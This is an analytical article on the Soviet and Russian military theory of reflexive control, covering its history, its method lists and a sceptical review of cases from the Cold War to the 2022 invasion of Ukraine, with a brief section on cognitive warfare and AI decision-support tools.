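# Reflexive control and AI-enabled cognitive warfare

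## What is reflexive control?

Reflexive control is a Soviet and Russian military theory about getting an opponent to voluntarily make a decision that harms it. The controller studies how its opponent, the target, reasons, then supplies information chosen to lead the target to the decision the controller wants. Vladimir Lefebvre, a mathematician and psychologist, developed the theory in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, and Soviet and then Russian officers turned it into methods for commanders. It is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because software can now do some of the controller's work, such as studying an opponent or fabricating evidence, and because commanders have begun to take advice from software that an opponent might mislead.

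*Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) describes the usual example, which comes from the Cold War. According to Thomas, the Soviets paraded fake intercontinental missiles with warheads that looked so large that observers would think each missile carried several. Foreign military attachés regularly attended the parades because they were among the few occasions for collecting military information legally, and the Soviets expected them to report home in detail. They also expected Western intelligence services to check the reports, so they prepared more false evidence for them to find. The aim was to lead foreign scientists who wanted to copy the advanced technology to a dead end, wasting their time and money.

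This story calls for some caution because Thomas, an American analyst of Russian military writing, took it from a single newspaper article, "Parade of Fakes", which Aleksei Baranov published in *Moskovskii komsomolets* in May 1999. The Dutch major Kamphuis retells it, but he reads no Russian and relies on Thomas for the Russian literature. Thomas describes what the Soviet side intended and does not name any laboratory that wasted a year on the fakes. Whether reflexive control has worked in war is a separate question. The case still illustrates the idea well, because nobody gave the West an order or even a false statement. Its own observers saw something, its own analysts checked it, and whatever they then decided to build or copy would have been their own decision.

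### From a computing centre to the General Staff

The theory grew out of cybernetics, the science of how complex systems steer themselves and one another, which Norbert Wiener and W. Ross Ashby developed in the West in the 1940s and 1950s. Soviet officials at first rejected cybernetics as a pseudoscience contrary to Marxism, but by 1956 they had changed their minds, largely because they wanted better technology and fewer costly decision errors. According to Chotikul's *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (1986), the next step came at the First Computer Center of the Soviet Ministry of Defence, where Lefebvre worked in a group that wrote algorithms for automated decision making. Chotikul wrote the study at the US Naval Postgraduate School and drew partly on Lefebvre's own testimony.

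Lefebvre's colleagues relied on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In 1963 he instead proposed a modelling system with one unit to simulate one's own decisions, a second to simulate the adversary's, and a third to decide. His critics objected that a sound plan must guarantee a result whatever the enemy does, so there is no need to guess the enemy's decisions. Lefebvre replied that the enemy also bases its decisions on information about the ground, its own and opposing troops, and their fighting ability. A side that can alter the flow of that information can lead the enemy to a choice that looks best to the enemy but is actually best for its opponent.

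A year later he gave the idea a notation, in which Π stands for a map of the situation, Πy for the map in the mind of the target, Y, and Πyx for Y's map as the controller, X, pictures it. The simplest act of reflexive control is the step Πyx → Πy, in which Y adopts the map that X designed for it. X can treat Y's goals or doctrine (its settled way of solving military problems) in the same way, and the strings of letters grow longer as each side takes more of the other's thinking into account. The notation helps keep track of whose picture of whose picture is meant, which is hard to do in ordinary language, but it makes no predictions by itself.

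Lefebvre's scheme also differed from ordinary cybernetics in its treatment of feedback, the return signal that shows an action's effect, such as the temperature reading a thermostat uses to control heating. According to Chotikul, Soviet experiments showed that reflexive control can succeed without feedback, although feedback helps in measuring the effect and correcting mistakes. She does not describe the experiments, and how widely the result applies is open to doubt. A controller who cannot see the target's response may still succeed, but has no way of knowing when to stop or whether the target has seen through the scheme.

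In 1968 a KGB officer named Panov wrote a classified report on the work, and Lefebvre told Chotikul that the whole subject became secret soon afterwards. She took the secrecy as a sign that the Soviet leadership valued the theory highly. That inference is weak because Lefebvre, the theory's founder, had moved to the United States in 1974 and was anxious for Americans to take it seriously. Much Soviet and Russian writing on the subject was also published openly. *Theory of Reflexive Control*, a Finnish study by Vasara that uses these public documents extensively, suggests that the air of secrecy in the Western debate may well be unfounded.

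Officers took up the theory in the 1970s. K. V. Tarakanov discussed it in a 1974 book on mathematics and armed conflict, as did V. V. Druzhinin, a colonel-general of the General Staff, and D. S. Kontorov two years later in *Problems of Military Systems Engineering*. Druzhinin and Kontorov named four main types: camouflage, disinformation, demonstration (letting the enemy learn that one is ready to act) and stimulation (conveying information that causes the enemy to act in a predetermined way). They also listed what the controller has to know, from the enemy's politics and military doctrine to its leaders' personal qualities, relations with one another and emotional state.

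When Major General M. D. Ionov began writing on the subject in the 1970s, no Soviet military encyclopaedia listed the term "reflexive control", so he wrote about "control of the enemy". He used the term in work published in the 1990s, when most of the texts that Western authors now cite appeared. Colonel S. Leonenko described how a commander's mind sorts information. Colonel S. A. Komov listed what he called "intellectual" methods of information warfare. F. Chausov, a naval captain, tried to quantify the risk of relying on these methods.

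Chausov's measure of risk partly concedes the objections of Lefebvre's early critics. He compared a plan's guaranteed effectiveness, which is the least it will achieve against any enemy action, with its situational effectiveness, which is what it should achieve in the situation the commander expects. The risk is the difference between them. If an attack has at least a 30 per cent chance of success whatever the defender does, and an 80 per cent chance if the defender takes the bait, a commander who counts on the bait is risking 50 percentage points on a guess about what the defender will think. Thomas (2019) records in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* that Chausov was still writing about reflexive control in 2017, and that a Russian dictionary of military terms published in 2018 has several entries for it and related terms. Interest in the theory has therefore outlasted the Cold War, though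 a dictionary entry does not establish how often commanders use it.

### Reasons, filters and degrees of reflex

Lefebvre defined reflexive control as a process in which one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions to another". The controller transmits premises rather than the decision itself, and the target draws the conclusion. Tarakanov's version makes this explicit, as the enemy logically infers its own decision from grounds that the other side has supplied. Thomas defines the term as conveying specially prepared information to a partner or an opponent to incline him to voluntarily make the decision that the initiator has chosen beforehand. This definition adds that the target may be a partner, such as the other party to a negotiation, and that the controller has a particular decision in view before it begins.

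Other definitions are looser. In *Cognitive Approach to Modeling Reflexive Management in Socio-Economic Systems*, Shemayev quotes Lefebvre alongside Clifford Reid, who called reflexive control a branch of control theory concerned with influencing other people's decisions. That definition would cover most advertising. Several Russian officers write of "forcing" the enemy to abandon a plan, which conflicts with the word "voluntarily". Chotikul distinguishes a constructive form, which leads the enemy to a decision that favours the controller, from a destructive form, which paralyses or disrupts the enemy's decision-making. The constructive form is the distinctive one. Armies have always tried to confuse each other's headquarters, and jamming a radio does that without any theory of how the listener thinks. Lefebvre's idea differs in claiming that a controller can know a target's reasoning well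 enough to choose the decision it leads to.

To do so, the controller has to understand what Leonenko called the filter, the stable set of concepts, knowledge, ideas and experience that a commander uses to separate useful information from useless and true from false. Kamphuis notes that a modern filter also includes the automated systems that process data for a headquarters. Every staff needs a filter because it receives more reports than it has time to read. For Leonenko, the chief task of reflexive control is to find the weak link in the filter and exploit it. In the missile case, the weak link may have been the ordinary professional rule of believing a report once a separate source confirms it. The rule is a good one, but it fails when the same people prepare both the report and the confirmation. Reflexive control may therefore work just as well against an intelligent opponent with consistent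 habits as against a stupid one.

The filter explains why Chotikul stresses plausibility. A deception has to fit both the target's assumptions about strategy and its view of the deceiver's doctrine, because people resist giving up basic beliefs and interpret new evidence to fit them. Confirming what a staff already thinks is therefore much easier than convincing it of something unfamiliar.

Kamphuis stresses that the "reflex" in the name refers to the controller's ability to imitate the opponent's thoughts and so predict its behaviour. "Reflection" is closer in English, since "reflex" misleads many readers into thinking of an involuntary reaction. Leonenko measured this ability in degrees. Suppose that army A must cross a river with a northern and a southern bridge, and that army B wants to stop it.

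- At degree zero, A ignores B altogether. It takes the northern bridge because the road there is better.
- At degree one, A has a model of B, but assumes that B pays no attention to A. It expects B to garrison the northern bridge out of habit, and so it goes south.
- At degree two, A recognises that B has a model of A. B watches the roads and sends its reserve wherever A seems to be heading, without suspecting that A might be putting on a show. A drives trucks north in daylight, waits for the reserve to follow them, and crosses in the south.

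Deliberate signalling starts at degree two, because at degree one A believes that B is not looking, so it has no reason to show B anything. Thomas reports the Russian view that the side with the highest degree of reflex has the best chance of winning. This seems doubtful as a general rule. If A goes a layer further and assumes that B will see through the trucks, it will cross in the north and meet a reserve that was fooled by them. The controller needs to be one layer ahead of the target's actual level, and can lose the battle by reasoning too many layers ahead as well as too few.

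Lefebvre applied this scale to whole nations. He told Chotikul that American society had a degree of zero, because Americans considered only their own view of the situation, and that Soviet society had a degree of one and was rising. These figures were not based on measurement and are best read as an émigré's warning to his new country.

### The methods of Ionov and Komov

Ionov sorted the means of passing information to an enemy into four groups, which Thomas describes as a checklist for commanders at all levels.

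The first item on Ionov's list is power pressure, which consists largely of real military actions. It includes shows of force, ultimatums, threats of sanctions, weapons tests, higher alert levels and limited strikes that put some of the enemy's forces out of action. Ionov also includes mercy toward an enemy's ally that has stopped fighting, presumably because other allies will notice.

Presenting false information includes building mock installations to make a weak place look strong, feigning weakness where one is strong, and deliberately "losing" critical documents. In this category, Ionov also includes leaving an encircled enemy a way out, although the way out may be genuine.

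The controller can influence the enemy's decision-making algorithm, the procedure by which the enemy moves from reports to orders. It may hold exercises that the enemy takes to follow a routine plan, or publish a deliberately distorted doctrine, so that the enemy applies its usual procedure to a false premise. This group of methods also includes strikes on command systems and key figures.

The fourth method is to change the time available for a decision. A controller may start combat unexpectedly, or pass on information about a similar earlier conflict, so that the enemy hastily adopts a ready-made answer.

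Reflexive control can therefore use physical actions as well as words and forgeries. In 2019 Thomas defined its stimulus as "information, an action, etc." A large military exercise near a border uses real tanks and fuel, but it serves as reflexive control through the conclusion that the neighbour is meant to draw from it. By the same test, some of Ionov's entries fall outside Lefebvre's definition. A missile strike on a command post, for example, removes the decision-makers instead of giving them reasons for a decision. Elsewhere Ionov also counted deliberate cruelty toward civilians and prisoners among the harsh forms of pressure on an enemy.

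He warned that an enemy may discover the operation and begin a counter-operation, and that better reconnaissance makes discovery more likely. He also considered coalitions difficult to control, because each member has its own aims and ways of thinking, and the controller has to model all of them.

Komov's list, from 1997, names effects where Ionov names means. The descriptions below follow Thomas's account of it.

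| Element | What the controller does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Creates a real or imaginary threat to a vital place, such as a flank, while the enemy prepares for battle | Landing craft gather off a distant coast, and the enemy rethinks its line of advance |
| Overload | Sends a flood of messages, or a mass of conflicting ones | Dozens of contradictory reports reach a headquarters on the eve of an offensive |
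| Paralysis | Creates the impression of a specific threat to a vital interest or weak spot | A rumour of sabotage at the only fuel depot halts a convoy |
| Exhaustion | Leads the enemy into useless operations | False alarms keep fighter crews in the air for a week |
| Deception | Leads the enemy to move forces to a supposedly threatened region before the fighting | Dummy tanks draw a reserve brigade into the wrong valley |
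| Division | Convinces the enemy that it must act against the interests of its coalition | A forged memorandum persuades one ally that another is about to make a separate peace |
| Pacification | Passes off preparations for attack as planned training | An annual exercise begins on schedule and turns into an invasion |
| Deterrence | Creates the impression of insurmountable superiority | Staged weapons tests persuade a neighbour not to mobilise |
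| Provocation | Draws the enemy into an action that benefits the controller | Gunners fire from beside a village, and the reply costs the enemy foreign support |
| Suggestion | Offers information that affects the enemy legally, morally or ideologically | A legal opinion convinces officers that an order is unlawful |
| Pressure | Offers information that discredits the government before its own people | Papers about corrupt arms contracts surface during a mobilisation |

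Some authors count eleven elements and others twelve because Thomas lists "overload" twice and Kamphuis lists it once. Thomas's first entry refers to large amounts of conflicting information, and the second to an excessive number of messages during the preparatory period.

The elements overlap considerably. Kamphuis notes that overload and paralysis can each contribute to exhaustion, and concludes that a commander must address all eleven elements to some degree to succeed. This does not follow, because if several elements produce the same effect, a commander would seem to need fewer of them. The missile parade used only deception and, as its intended result, exhaustion. It is more useful to distinguish elements that push the target toward a particular act, such as provocation, from elements that only impair its judgement, such as overload. A flood of contradictory messages gives the target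 no reason to choose one act over another, so it is reflexive control in the narrow sense only when the controller wants the target to hesitate.

### Maskirovka, propaganda and perception management

Maskirovka is the Russian term for military concealment and deception, including camouflage, decoys and feints. It is older than reflexive control; the Russian army had a school for it by 1904. Chotikul describes its purpose as distorting the enemy's view of Soviet missions, positions and objectives, and Kamphuis calls reflexive control a refinement of it. Maskirovka can succeed by hiding something, as when camouflage netting keeps a tank from being noticed, but reflexive control requires the target to notice something, draw a conclusion and act on it. Reflexive control often uses maskirovka, which can also be used on its own.

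Propaganda tries to change what large numbers of people believe or feel, while reflexive control aims at one decision by someone with the power to make it. Komov's "pressure" is propaganda, but it becomes reflexive control when the controller uses public anger to push a government toward a choice the controller has selected in advance.

"Perception management", the American term for shaping what foreign audiences and leaders perceive, is the hardest of the three to distinguish from reflexive control. Thomas calls it the closest American equivalent but argues that controlling a subject goes further than managing one. The British researcher Keir Giles has reported that Russian authors have partly replaced the phrase "reflexive control" with "perception management". Kamphuis agrees with Thomas that the two differ, because the Soviet theory is older than Western thinking about information operations.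 However, an older concept can still be the same as a newer one, and Thomas acknowledges in a note that Leonenko's definition resembles how British and American theorists see the purpose of deception.

The remaining distinction is an assumption about predictability. Vasara writes that the Russian approach assumes a planner can anticipate the response to specific information fed through a specific channel, and contrasts this with Western thinking. An American planner could share the Russian planner's goal but treat the opponent's response as a matter of probability. The word "control" implies more certainty than that, and this claim of predictability is the part of the theory that most needs testing.

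### Cognitive warfare and the AI terms

Cognitive warfare is a much newer and broader term than reflexive control. It refers to efforts in conflict to change how people or organisations perceive, reason and decide. NATO's approved concept describes it as "the fight for cognitive superiority" (quoted in Small Wars Journal) and includes both military and non-military activities, in peace as well as in war. Girodano (2026), who has worked on NATO's studies of the subject since 2018, argues in *Cognitive Warfare 2026* that it is more than psychological operations with better tools.

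The scope of cognitive warfare is unsettled. In Krewson's *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon* (2025), the architect of the NATO concept includes attacks on machine cognition as well as on human minds. *Cognitive Warfare* (Rushing, Hersch and Xu, 2026) defines cognitive warfare as a sustained contest over human decision-making and treats technology as a means of reaching people. It also criticises the lack of a consistent definition. The United States defence authorisation act for 2026 orders the Pentagon to propose one, with a deadline of 31 March 2026 according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

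Reflexive control is narrower than cognitive warfare on either account. Krewson's examples of the battlefield include families looking at their phones in a café, and at that breadth it is hard to say what would count as failure. A controller in Lefebvre's sense has chosen a target and the decision the target should make, and fails if the target decides otherwise. But Rushing and colleagues are surely right that such a contest runs in both directions and over long periods. Months of distrust may determine which reports a staff believes when it has to make a crucial decision. In Leonenko's terms, a patient opponent can reshape the filter before using it.

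A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and can then write, converse, analyse documents and, when its operators connect it to other software, carry out tasks. ChatGPT is built on such models. A controller might use one to study an opponent's public statements, draft forged papers, or hold thousands of conversations at once. How much this would add to what human staffs already do is an empirical question.

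A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions for a human decision-maker. It might rank reports by urgency, mark suspected targets on a map or compare possible routes, and some systems now contain language models. In Leonenko's terms, the software takes over part of the commander's filter. Jaitner and Kantola, in *Applying Principles of Reflexive Control in Information and Cyber Operations*, point out that the Russian understanding of information covers both technical data and the content of human thought, so Russian planners need no new theory to treat a computer as a target. Leonenko wrote in 1995 that a computer may expose a trick because it is fast and accurate, or be fooled by one because it has no intuition.

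## Has reflexive control worked?

Armies have always deceived one another, so examples of successful deception are not enough to show that reflexive control works. Lefebvre's more specific claim is that a controller can choose the enemy's decision in advance and then supply the reasons that lead to it. To credit the theory with a success, a historian would need to know which decision the controller wanted and whether the target made it, and would need some reason to think the target would have decided differently without the planted information. Hardly any of the cases in the literature include all of this evidence.

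The case that best fits reflexive control is Operation Bagration, which predates the theory. In the summer of 1944 the Red Army secretly massed forces against the German Army Group Centre in Belarus, while large armoured formations stayed in Ukraine, where the German command already expected the main attack. As the commentator Wadenstrom recounts, the Germans kept a large part of their mobile reserves in the south, and the offensive fell on Belarus. Yugoslav forces used deception on a smaller scale in Kosovo in 1999, where, according to Thomas, they fooled NATO's sensors and NATO fired at fakes. Both cases are good evidence that deception can steer a decision. But the planners of Bagration worked two decades before Lefebvre, and this kind of deception doesn't require his notation. The cases that writers credit to reflexive control itself are mostly weaker.

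### Moscow, 1993

In October 1993, opponents of President Boris Yeltsin occupied the Russian parliament building, known as the White House. Their leaders were Ruslan Khasbulatov, the speaker, who was a Chechen, and Alexander Rutskoi, the former vice-president. They refused to leave and would not even come out to speak to their supporters around the building, probably because they feared that police in the crowd would overpower them.

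Thomas reports that the security services then devised a plan in which the police let protesters overrun one of their communications posts on the day of a huge demonstration. The authorities then used an inactive frequency to broadcast what sounded like two senior interior ministry officers discussing how they would storm the building. One kept repeating that his men must get "the Chechen" and kill him if they had to. Within minutes Khasbulatov and Rutskoi appeared on the balcony and told the crowd to capture the Ostankino television station, which gave Yeltsin a reason to act against them.

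If this is true, it is an excellent example of reflexive control, since the two men chose to do what ruined them. But Thomas heard it from a single interior ministry lieutenant, in Moscow in 1994. He cites nothing from Khasbulatov or Rutskoi, who could have said whether they heard the broadcast and believed it. Their supposed reasoning is also odd, because people who expect an assault would normally want the crowd to stay where it is. They may instead have thought they were winning, since their supporters had just overrun a police post. The planners wanted the occupiers out of the building, but it is unclear whether they wanted an attack on a television station. The story may have become more specific after the outcome was known.

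### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Some Russians believe that the United States has used reflexive control most successfully. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to build defences against ballistic missiles. In the Russian account that Thomas describes, the programme led the Soviet Union to exhaust its economy by spending more than it could afford to match American achievements, some of which had been announced but were largely unreal. Major General N. I. Turko, an instructor at the General Staff Academy, seems to have believed that American information weapons of this kind did more to bring down the Soviet Union than any other weapon.

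The United States would have been trying to lead Soviet leaders into a ruinous increase in spending. Thomas reports this belief but cites no American plan to cause that spending, no figure for its size, and no Soviet decision that the programme changed. An American government that sincerely wanted a missile shield would have put the same pressure on Moscow. The belief is also attractive to officers whose state had collapsed, because it attributes a long economic failure to a clever enemy operation.

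Once people start reasoning this way, it is hard to stop, and they can come to see almost any American proposal as reflexive control. Some Russians asked whether the American concept of information warfare was a trap, meant to draw Russia into another race it could not afford. In 2005 the Russian deterrence specialist V. Kovalev wrote that even joint US-Russian modelling of nuclear deterrence gave the Americans excellent opportunities for reflexive control over Russia.

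### The Sarajevo market, 1995

On 28 August 1995 an explosion killed dozens of people at the Markale market in Sarajevo, which Bosnian Serb forces were besieging. Two days later NATO began a bombing campaign against those forces. Thomas cites the incident as a memorable example of reflexive control from a Russian perspective. News channels blamed a Serbian mortar within minutes, but according to Thomas an analysis of the craters and other evidence cast doubt on that report. Colonel Andrei Demurenko, the Russian chief of staff of the United Nations sector in Sarajevo, did not deny that the Serbs might be guilty, but he held that somebody had made the incident look as if it happened in a certain way to confuse decision-makers. An American and a Canadian officer supported his doubts.

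The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later examined the shelling in *Prosecutor v. Dragomir Milošević* (2007), the trial of the general who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around the city. According to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, the judges concluded that a 120-millimetre mortar shell fired from the corps's positions hit the market, killing 34 people and wounding 78. They rejected the defence's claim that somebody had staged the massacre with a static explosive. Tom Knustad, a UN military observer who was at his post when the shell landed, had testified that it came from Bosnian Serb territory.

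Some disagreement remains. Detektor's *Former UN Observer Says Markale Market Bombing Caused by Bosnian Army Shelling* (2015) covers the testimony of another UN observer, Paul Conway, at the trial of the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić. Conway said he later found a Bosnian Army position with at least four mortars pointing towards the city. He also said he could not establish where the fire had come from that day, so his evidence is much weaker than the headline suggests.

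The appeal judgment is also easy to misread. Detektor's *29 godina zatvora za dvije godine terora nad Sarajlijama* (2009) reports that the judges cleared Milošević of planning and ordering the Markale market attack because he was in Belgrade for medical treatment while his deputy gave the orders. They also cleared him of another market shelling because they could not be sure where the projectiles came from, which suggests that they had no such doubt about Markale. Thomas wrote in 2004, before either judgment. On the evidence since then, his opening example of reflexive control was most probably an ordinary mortar attack on civilians.

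### Crimea, 2014

In early 2014 soldiers without insignia took control of Crimea, and Russia annexed it almost without bloodshed while denying any involvement. The Dutch marine officer de Kievit judges that reflexive control was very successful there, and Kamphuis and other Dutch officers have also analysed the campaign as reflexive control. On this reading, Russia wanted the Ukrainian government to hold its fire and foreign governments to hesitate, and the unmarked uniforms and the denials gave both a reason to wait.

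Both did wait, which is consistent with reflexive control, but the cause is much less certain. Ukraine's president had just fled, its new government had hardly begun to work, and Russia already had a large naval base on the peninsula. The government might well have held its fire even if the soldiers had worn Russian flags. Saíz Lasheras (2025), in *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad*, denies that Crimea was a case of reflexive control, and refers readers to a 2019 article by Konyshev and Parfenov without setting out its arguments. Proponents and sceptics agree on what happened, but neither have produced records of the discussions in Kyiv or Moscow that would show why.

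### The invasion of 2022

De Kievit's 2023 study in the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator*, based on his bachelor's thesis, examines a single campaign in much more detail. It covers the period from the start of 2021 to the first month of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He works with twelve mechanisms, which are Komov's eleven elements and "disruption". He adds disruption, based on Leonenko's remarks, to cover action against computers and sensors. He finds nine of the twelve in use, for four objectives.

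The first was to make the Ukrainian population welcome the invasion, or at least not resist it. Throughout 2021 Russian state media portrayed President Zelensky as a Nazi, a drug addict and an American puppet who was planning a genocide of Russian speakers. De Kievit classes this as suggestion. In July Putin published an essay on the historical unity of Russians and Ukrainians, which de Kievit classes as division because it tried to turn Ukrainians against their own national interest. Both efforts failed. People in the largely Russian-speaking south dug trenches and tracked Russian troop movements, and the army turned volunteers away because it had too few weapons. In January 2022 hackers defaced government websites with a warning to expect the worst, but this did not scare off recruits either.

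Russia's second objective was to keep the Ukrainian command's attention on the Donbas, the eastern region where the two sides had fought since 2014. Russia said its troop build-ups were exercises, and when it announced a withdrawal in April 2021 it left much of the heavy equipment in place. Early in 2022 it sent loaded landing ships from the Baltic to the Black Sea through the English Channel and the Strait of Gibraltar, where NATO was almost certain to see them. Some experts thought it would have made more military sense to send the troops overland and load them onto ships quietly in Crimea. De Kievit concludes that Russia wanted NATO to see the ships and tell Ukraine, which would then expect a limited attack in the south-east. When the invasion came, Ukraine's best units were near the Donbas, and Russian troops near Kyiv reportedly outnumbered the defenders by twelve to one.

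This is the closest the study comes to a success, but there is reason to doubt it. The ratio comes from a newspaper reconstruction of the battle, and it describes the balance of forces without explaining it. Ukraine had been at war in the Donbas for eight years, so its best units would probably have been there whatever the ships did. This fits the theory, since Chotikul held that a controller does best by confirming what the target already believes. But when the target already holds a belief, it is hard to tell whether confirming it made any difference. Settling the question would take testimony from a Ukrainian staff officer, or a document, showing that a brigade stayed in the east because of something Russia had deliberately displayed. De Kievit writes only that the mechanisms "seem to have had a beneficial effect", and Ukraine held Kyiv anyway.

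The third objective De Kievit identifies is to reduce Ukraine's fighting power in the first days, and the actions taken towards it had real effects. Hackers attacked a ground station of the Viasat satellite network, which the Ukrainian army used for its communications, and an official later called the result "a really huge loss". Other hackers wiped government computers. Jamming put so many air defences out of action that the air force had to take over their work, and decoys drew fire from the remaining batteries, exposing them to attack. Most of this is not reflexive control, because cutting off a commander's communications does not give him a reason to choose one course over another. The decoys do count as reflexive control, because the crews saw something, drew a conclusion and fired. De Kievit also argues that the wiped computers forced the army to improvise, since it had to assume that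 the intruders had read its plans. That would count too, but it is his inference.

The last objective was to end the fighting quickly. In a video, Putin urged the Ukrainian army to overthrow the government. Russian generals contacted their Ukrainian counterparts, and automated accounts sent text messages to lower-ranking officers. The state news agency TASS claimed air superiority that Russia did not have, and hackers put an AI-generated video of Zelensky surrendering on a television station's website. Ukrainian officers did not mutiny or give up. De Kievit sees one possible effect in June, when Ukraine, having seen what Russian forces did to Mariupol, withdrew from Sievierodonetsk a week after refusing an ultimatum. But the Ukrainian troops there were nearly surrounded, which is an ordinary reason to withdraw, and they did not surrender.

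De Kievit concludes that reflexive control "mostly failed" in 2022, but his classification makes it difficult to tell how much reflexive control Russia attempted. He does not list Komov's "deception" among the nine mechanisms he observed, although Komov defined it as leading the enemy to move forces to a supposedly threatened region, which is close to what de Kievit thinks Russia attempted in the Donbas. If a single action can fit several categories, and almost any hostile act fits at least one, then finding nine of the twelve mechanisms is not much evidence that Russian planners were using the list. He presents no Russian planning document. To his credit, he records the failures as carefully as the apparent successes.

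### How far Russia misled itself

Reflexive control requires an accurate understanding of how the target thinks, which the Russian leadership lacked in 2022. De Kievit points to a bloodied vest found in Bucha that had belonged to a member of OMON, Russia's riot police. OMON's task was to suppress unrest in Kyiv after its capture, yet its members were travelling among the front-line units. The column that approached Kyiv was also poorly defended and badly supplied. This physical evidence suggests that the planners expected little resistance, and it is more reliable than any later statement about their intentions.

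It is harder to say why the planners expected so little resistance. Wadenstrom argues that the feedback in the Russian system had become corrupt. The Federal Security Service (FSB) had enlarged its Ukraine department, assigned officers to Ukrainian regions and built networks of agents and prospective collaborators. It also reported on how well this influence was working. Wadenstrom compares the result with *pripiski*, the Soviet habit of padding production figures. In Uzbekistan, officials reported cotton that nobody had grown, and planners relied on those figures. Many people knew the figures were false, but each level had a reason to pass them on. He sees the same habit in the Russian army, which recorded missing soldiers as present and unmaintained vehicles as ready.

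The explanation is plausible, but Wadenstrom gives no sources for it and concedes that the exact mechanism is difficult to establish. The security service may have flattered its superiors, agents may have exaggerated their own importance, or Putin may have listened only to what matched his existing view. Bad estimates also don't require an authoritarian system. Many people in the West overestimated the Russian army without any fear of the Kremlin to distort their reports, and *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (Renz, 2023) discusses why.

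The plan also had some chance of success. Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, to open the runway for transport aircraft carrying about a thousand more. Wadenstrom thinks the government could have faced a very different situation if they had held the airport. The false picture led the Kremlin to misjudge the odds and take an enormous risk. There is no sign that Ukraine planted the picture, so this was not Ukrainian reflexive control. But the error suggests that a state with a long tradition of studying its opponents' reasoning may still misunderstand them. In Lefebvre's basic step, the target adopts a map that the controller has designed for it, so the controller must know which map the target will accept.

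### The trouble with counting successes

In most of these cases, somebody applied the label after the event. In his 2019 paper, for example, Thomas presents an article by the Russian military writer V. L. Makhnin as a discussion of the conflict in Ukraine, and connects its phrase about strangling the enemy in a "friendly" embrace with Putin's truce talks with the Ukrainian president. But Makhnin's article appeared in the first issue of *Military Thought* for 2013, a year before the conflict began. Thomas also counts as reflexive control a 2012 email that offered supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny instructions for a rally and infected their computers when they opened the attachment. The recipients did choose to open it, but by that standard every fraudulent email that deceives its recipient is reflexive control.

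Success is also hard to judge because the method requires the controller to keep their intention secret. Wadenstrom considers a drone carrying explosives at Leipzig airport. Its senders may have wanted it to destroy supplies for Ukraine, or they may have wanted the Germans to find it and worry about their own security instead. Anyone who assumes the second motive can count the drone as a success whether or not it explodes.

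Russia's nuclear threats raise a related problem. Wadenstrom argues that they did not stop Western support for Ukraine but affected its timing and restrictions. That seems right, but ordinary deterrence explains the caution equally well, since officials can become careful when a nuclear power threatens escalation without anyone manipulating their reasoning. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, goes further in headlines collected on its *Reflexive control* tag page. It credits a Russian reflexive control campaign with delaying American Tomahawk missiles in one, and blames "Russian nuclear mind games" for the death of Ukraine's victory plan in another. The governments may have had their own reasons for the delays, and the label directs attention away from them. It lets critics of Western caution explain a decision they regret by the enemy's cunning, much as it did for the Russians who blamed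 Reagan's missile programme.

Most failures never become public. A staff that ignores a planted report may never learn that it was planted, and the side that planted it has no reason to publicise the failure. A perfect success would also stay hidden, because the target would go on believing that the decision was its own. The known cases are therefore those that came to light or that somebody wanted to claim, and nobody can calculate a success rate from them. In a 2018 study for Canada's defence research agency, quoted by Saíz Lasheras, Keir Giles and two colleagues warned that it is rather easy to overestimate the success of such campaigns and so give Russian operations too much credit. They also judged reflexive control fragile, and fairly easy to counter once the target knows about it.

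### Working doctrine or Western legend?

It is also unclear whether Russian commanders use the theory at all. In *Handbook of Russian Information Warfare*, Giles (2016) found the phrase "reflexive control" far more often in recent Western writing than in Russian sources. He reports that in Russian it now refers mainly to reflective practice in education and personnel management. He keeps the term because Western analysts use it so widely and have no suitable replacement. He also cautions that most of the Russian authors he quotes claim to be describing what foreign powers do to Russia, so a Russian article about manipulating an enemy may be warning readers about foreign methods rather than proposing that Russia use them.

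Thomas can answer that the idea stayed in use after the term became less popular. Besides Chausov's articles and the 2018 dictionary, he cites other Russian authors who used the term in most years from 2002 to 2015, on subjects from air defence to nuclear deterrence. He also sees the idea in a 2011 Ministry of Defence document that doesn't use the term, but whose definition of information war includes forcing a state "to make decisions in the interests of their opponents". This document is weak evidence, since sanctions and ultimatums can also force a state to do that. De Kievit relies on similar hints in speeches by two senior Russian generals, one of whom said that non-military measures should outnumber military ones by four to one. The journal articles are much better evidence that officers discuss reflexive control, but they don't show that officers order its use.

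*The continuity and discontinuity of fundamental military concepts in Russian military thought* (Yüksel, 2023) traces five Russian military concepts across 150 years and examines whether each survived and whether strategy depended on it. Combat readiness, for example, meets both criteria. Reflexive control survived the 1990s, but Yüksel classes it as "essentially contested", meaning that officers broadly agreed on the idea but disagreed about its use. Reformers wanted to make it part of information warfare. Traditionalists, who held most of the senior posts, treated it as a kind of psychological operation for the period before a war. One critic, V. I. Orlyansky, wrote in 2008 that the effect of information on people was "estimated today as rather low" and that it was probably too early to say such methods really existed.

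Supporters of the continuity view can fairly reply that Yüksel's account stops in 2010, before Russia annexed Crimea and before several of the articles that Thomas cites. Still, it would be strange for Western analysts to trust the method more than many Russian officers did.

The Spanish scholar Saíz Lasheras is the most sceptical. In his view, reflexive control is a mathematical model of choice, comparable to game theory, which Western writers have bundled with "hybrid warfare" and the "Gerasimov doctrine", a supposed Russian master plan whose inventor, Mark Galeotti, has publicly admitted that it does not exist. The 2015 NATO Defense College paper is an example of such writing, combining reflexive control with the Soviet theory of deep operations and a core of elite troops to explain Moscow's "disguised blitzkrieg". Saíz Lasheras objects that Russian debates about hybrid war do not mention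 reflexive control. He also argues that a model of one commander's choice in a bounded situation may be useful, but that no serious planner would try to steer a whole society towards a chosen decision, because it is a complex system in which tiny initial differences lead to enormous ones later. The events of 2022 fit this argument loosely. The campaigns aimed at the Ukrainian public failed, and the one plausible success concerned where a military staff positioned its forces, although direct approaches to Ukrainian generals also failed.

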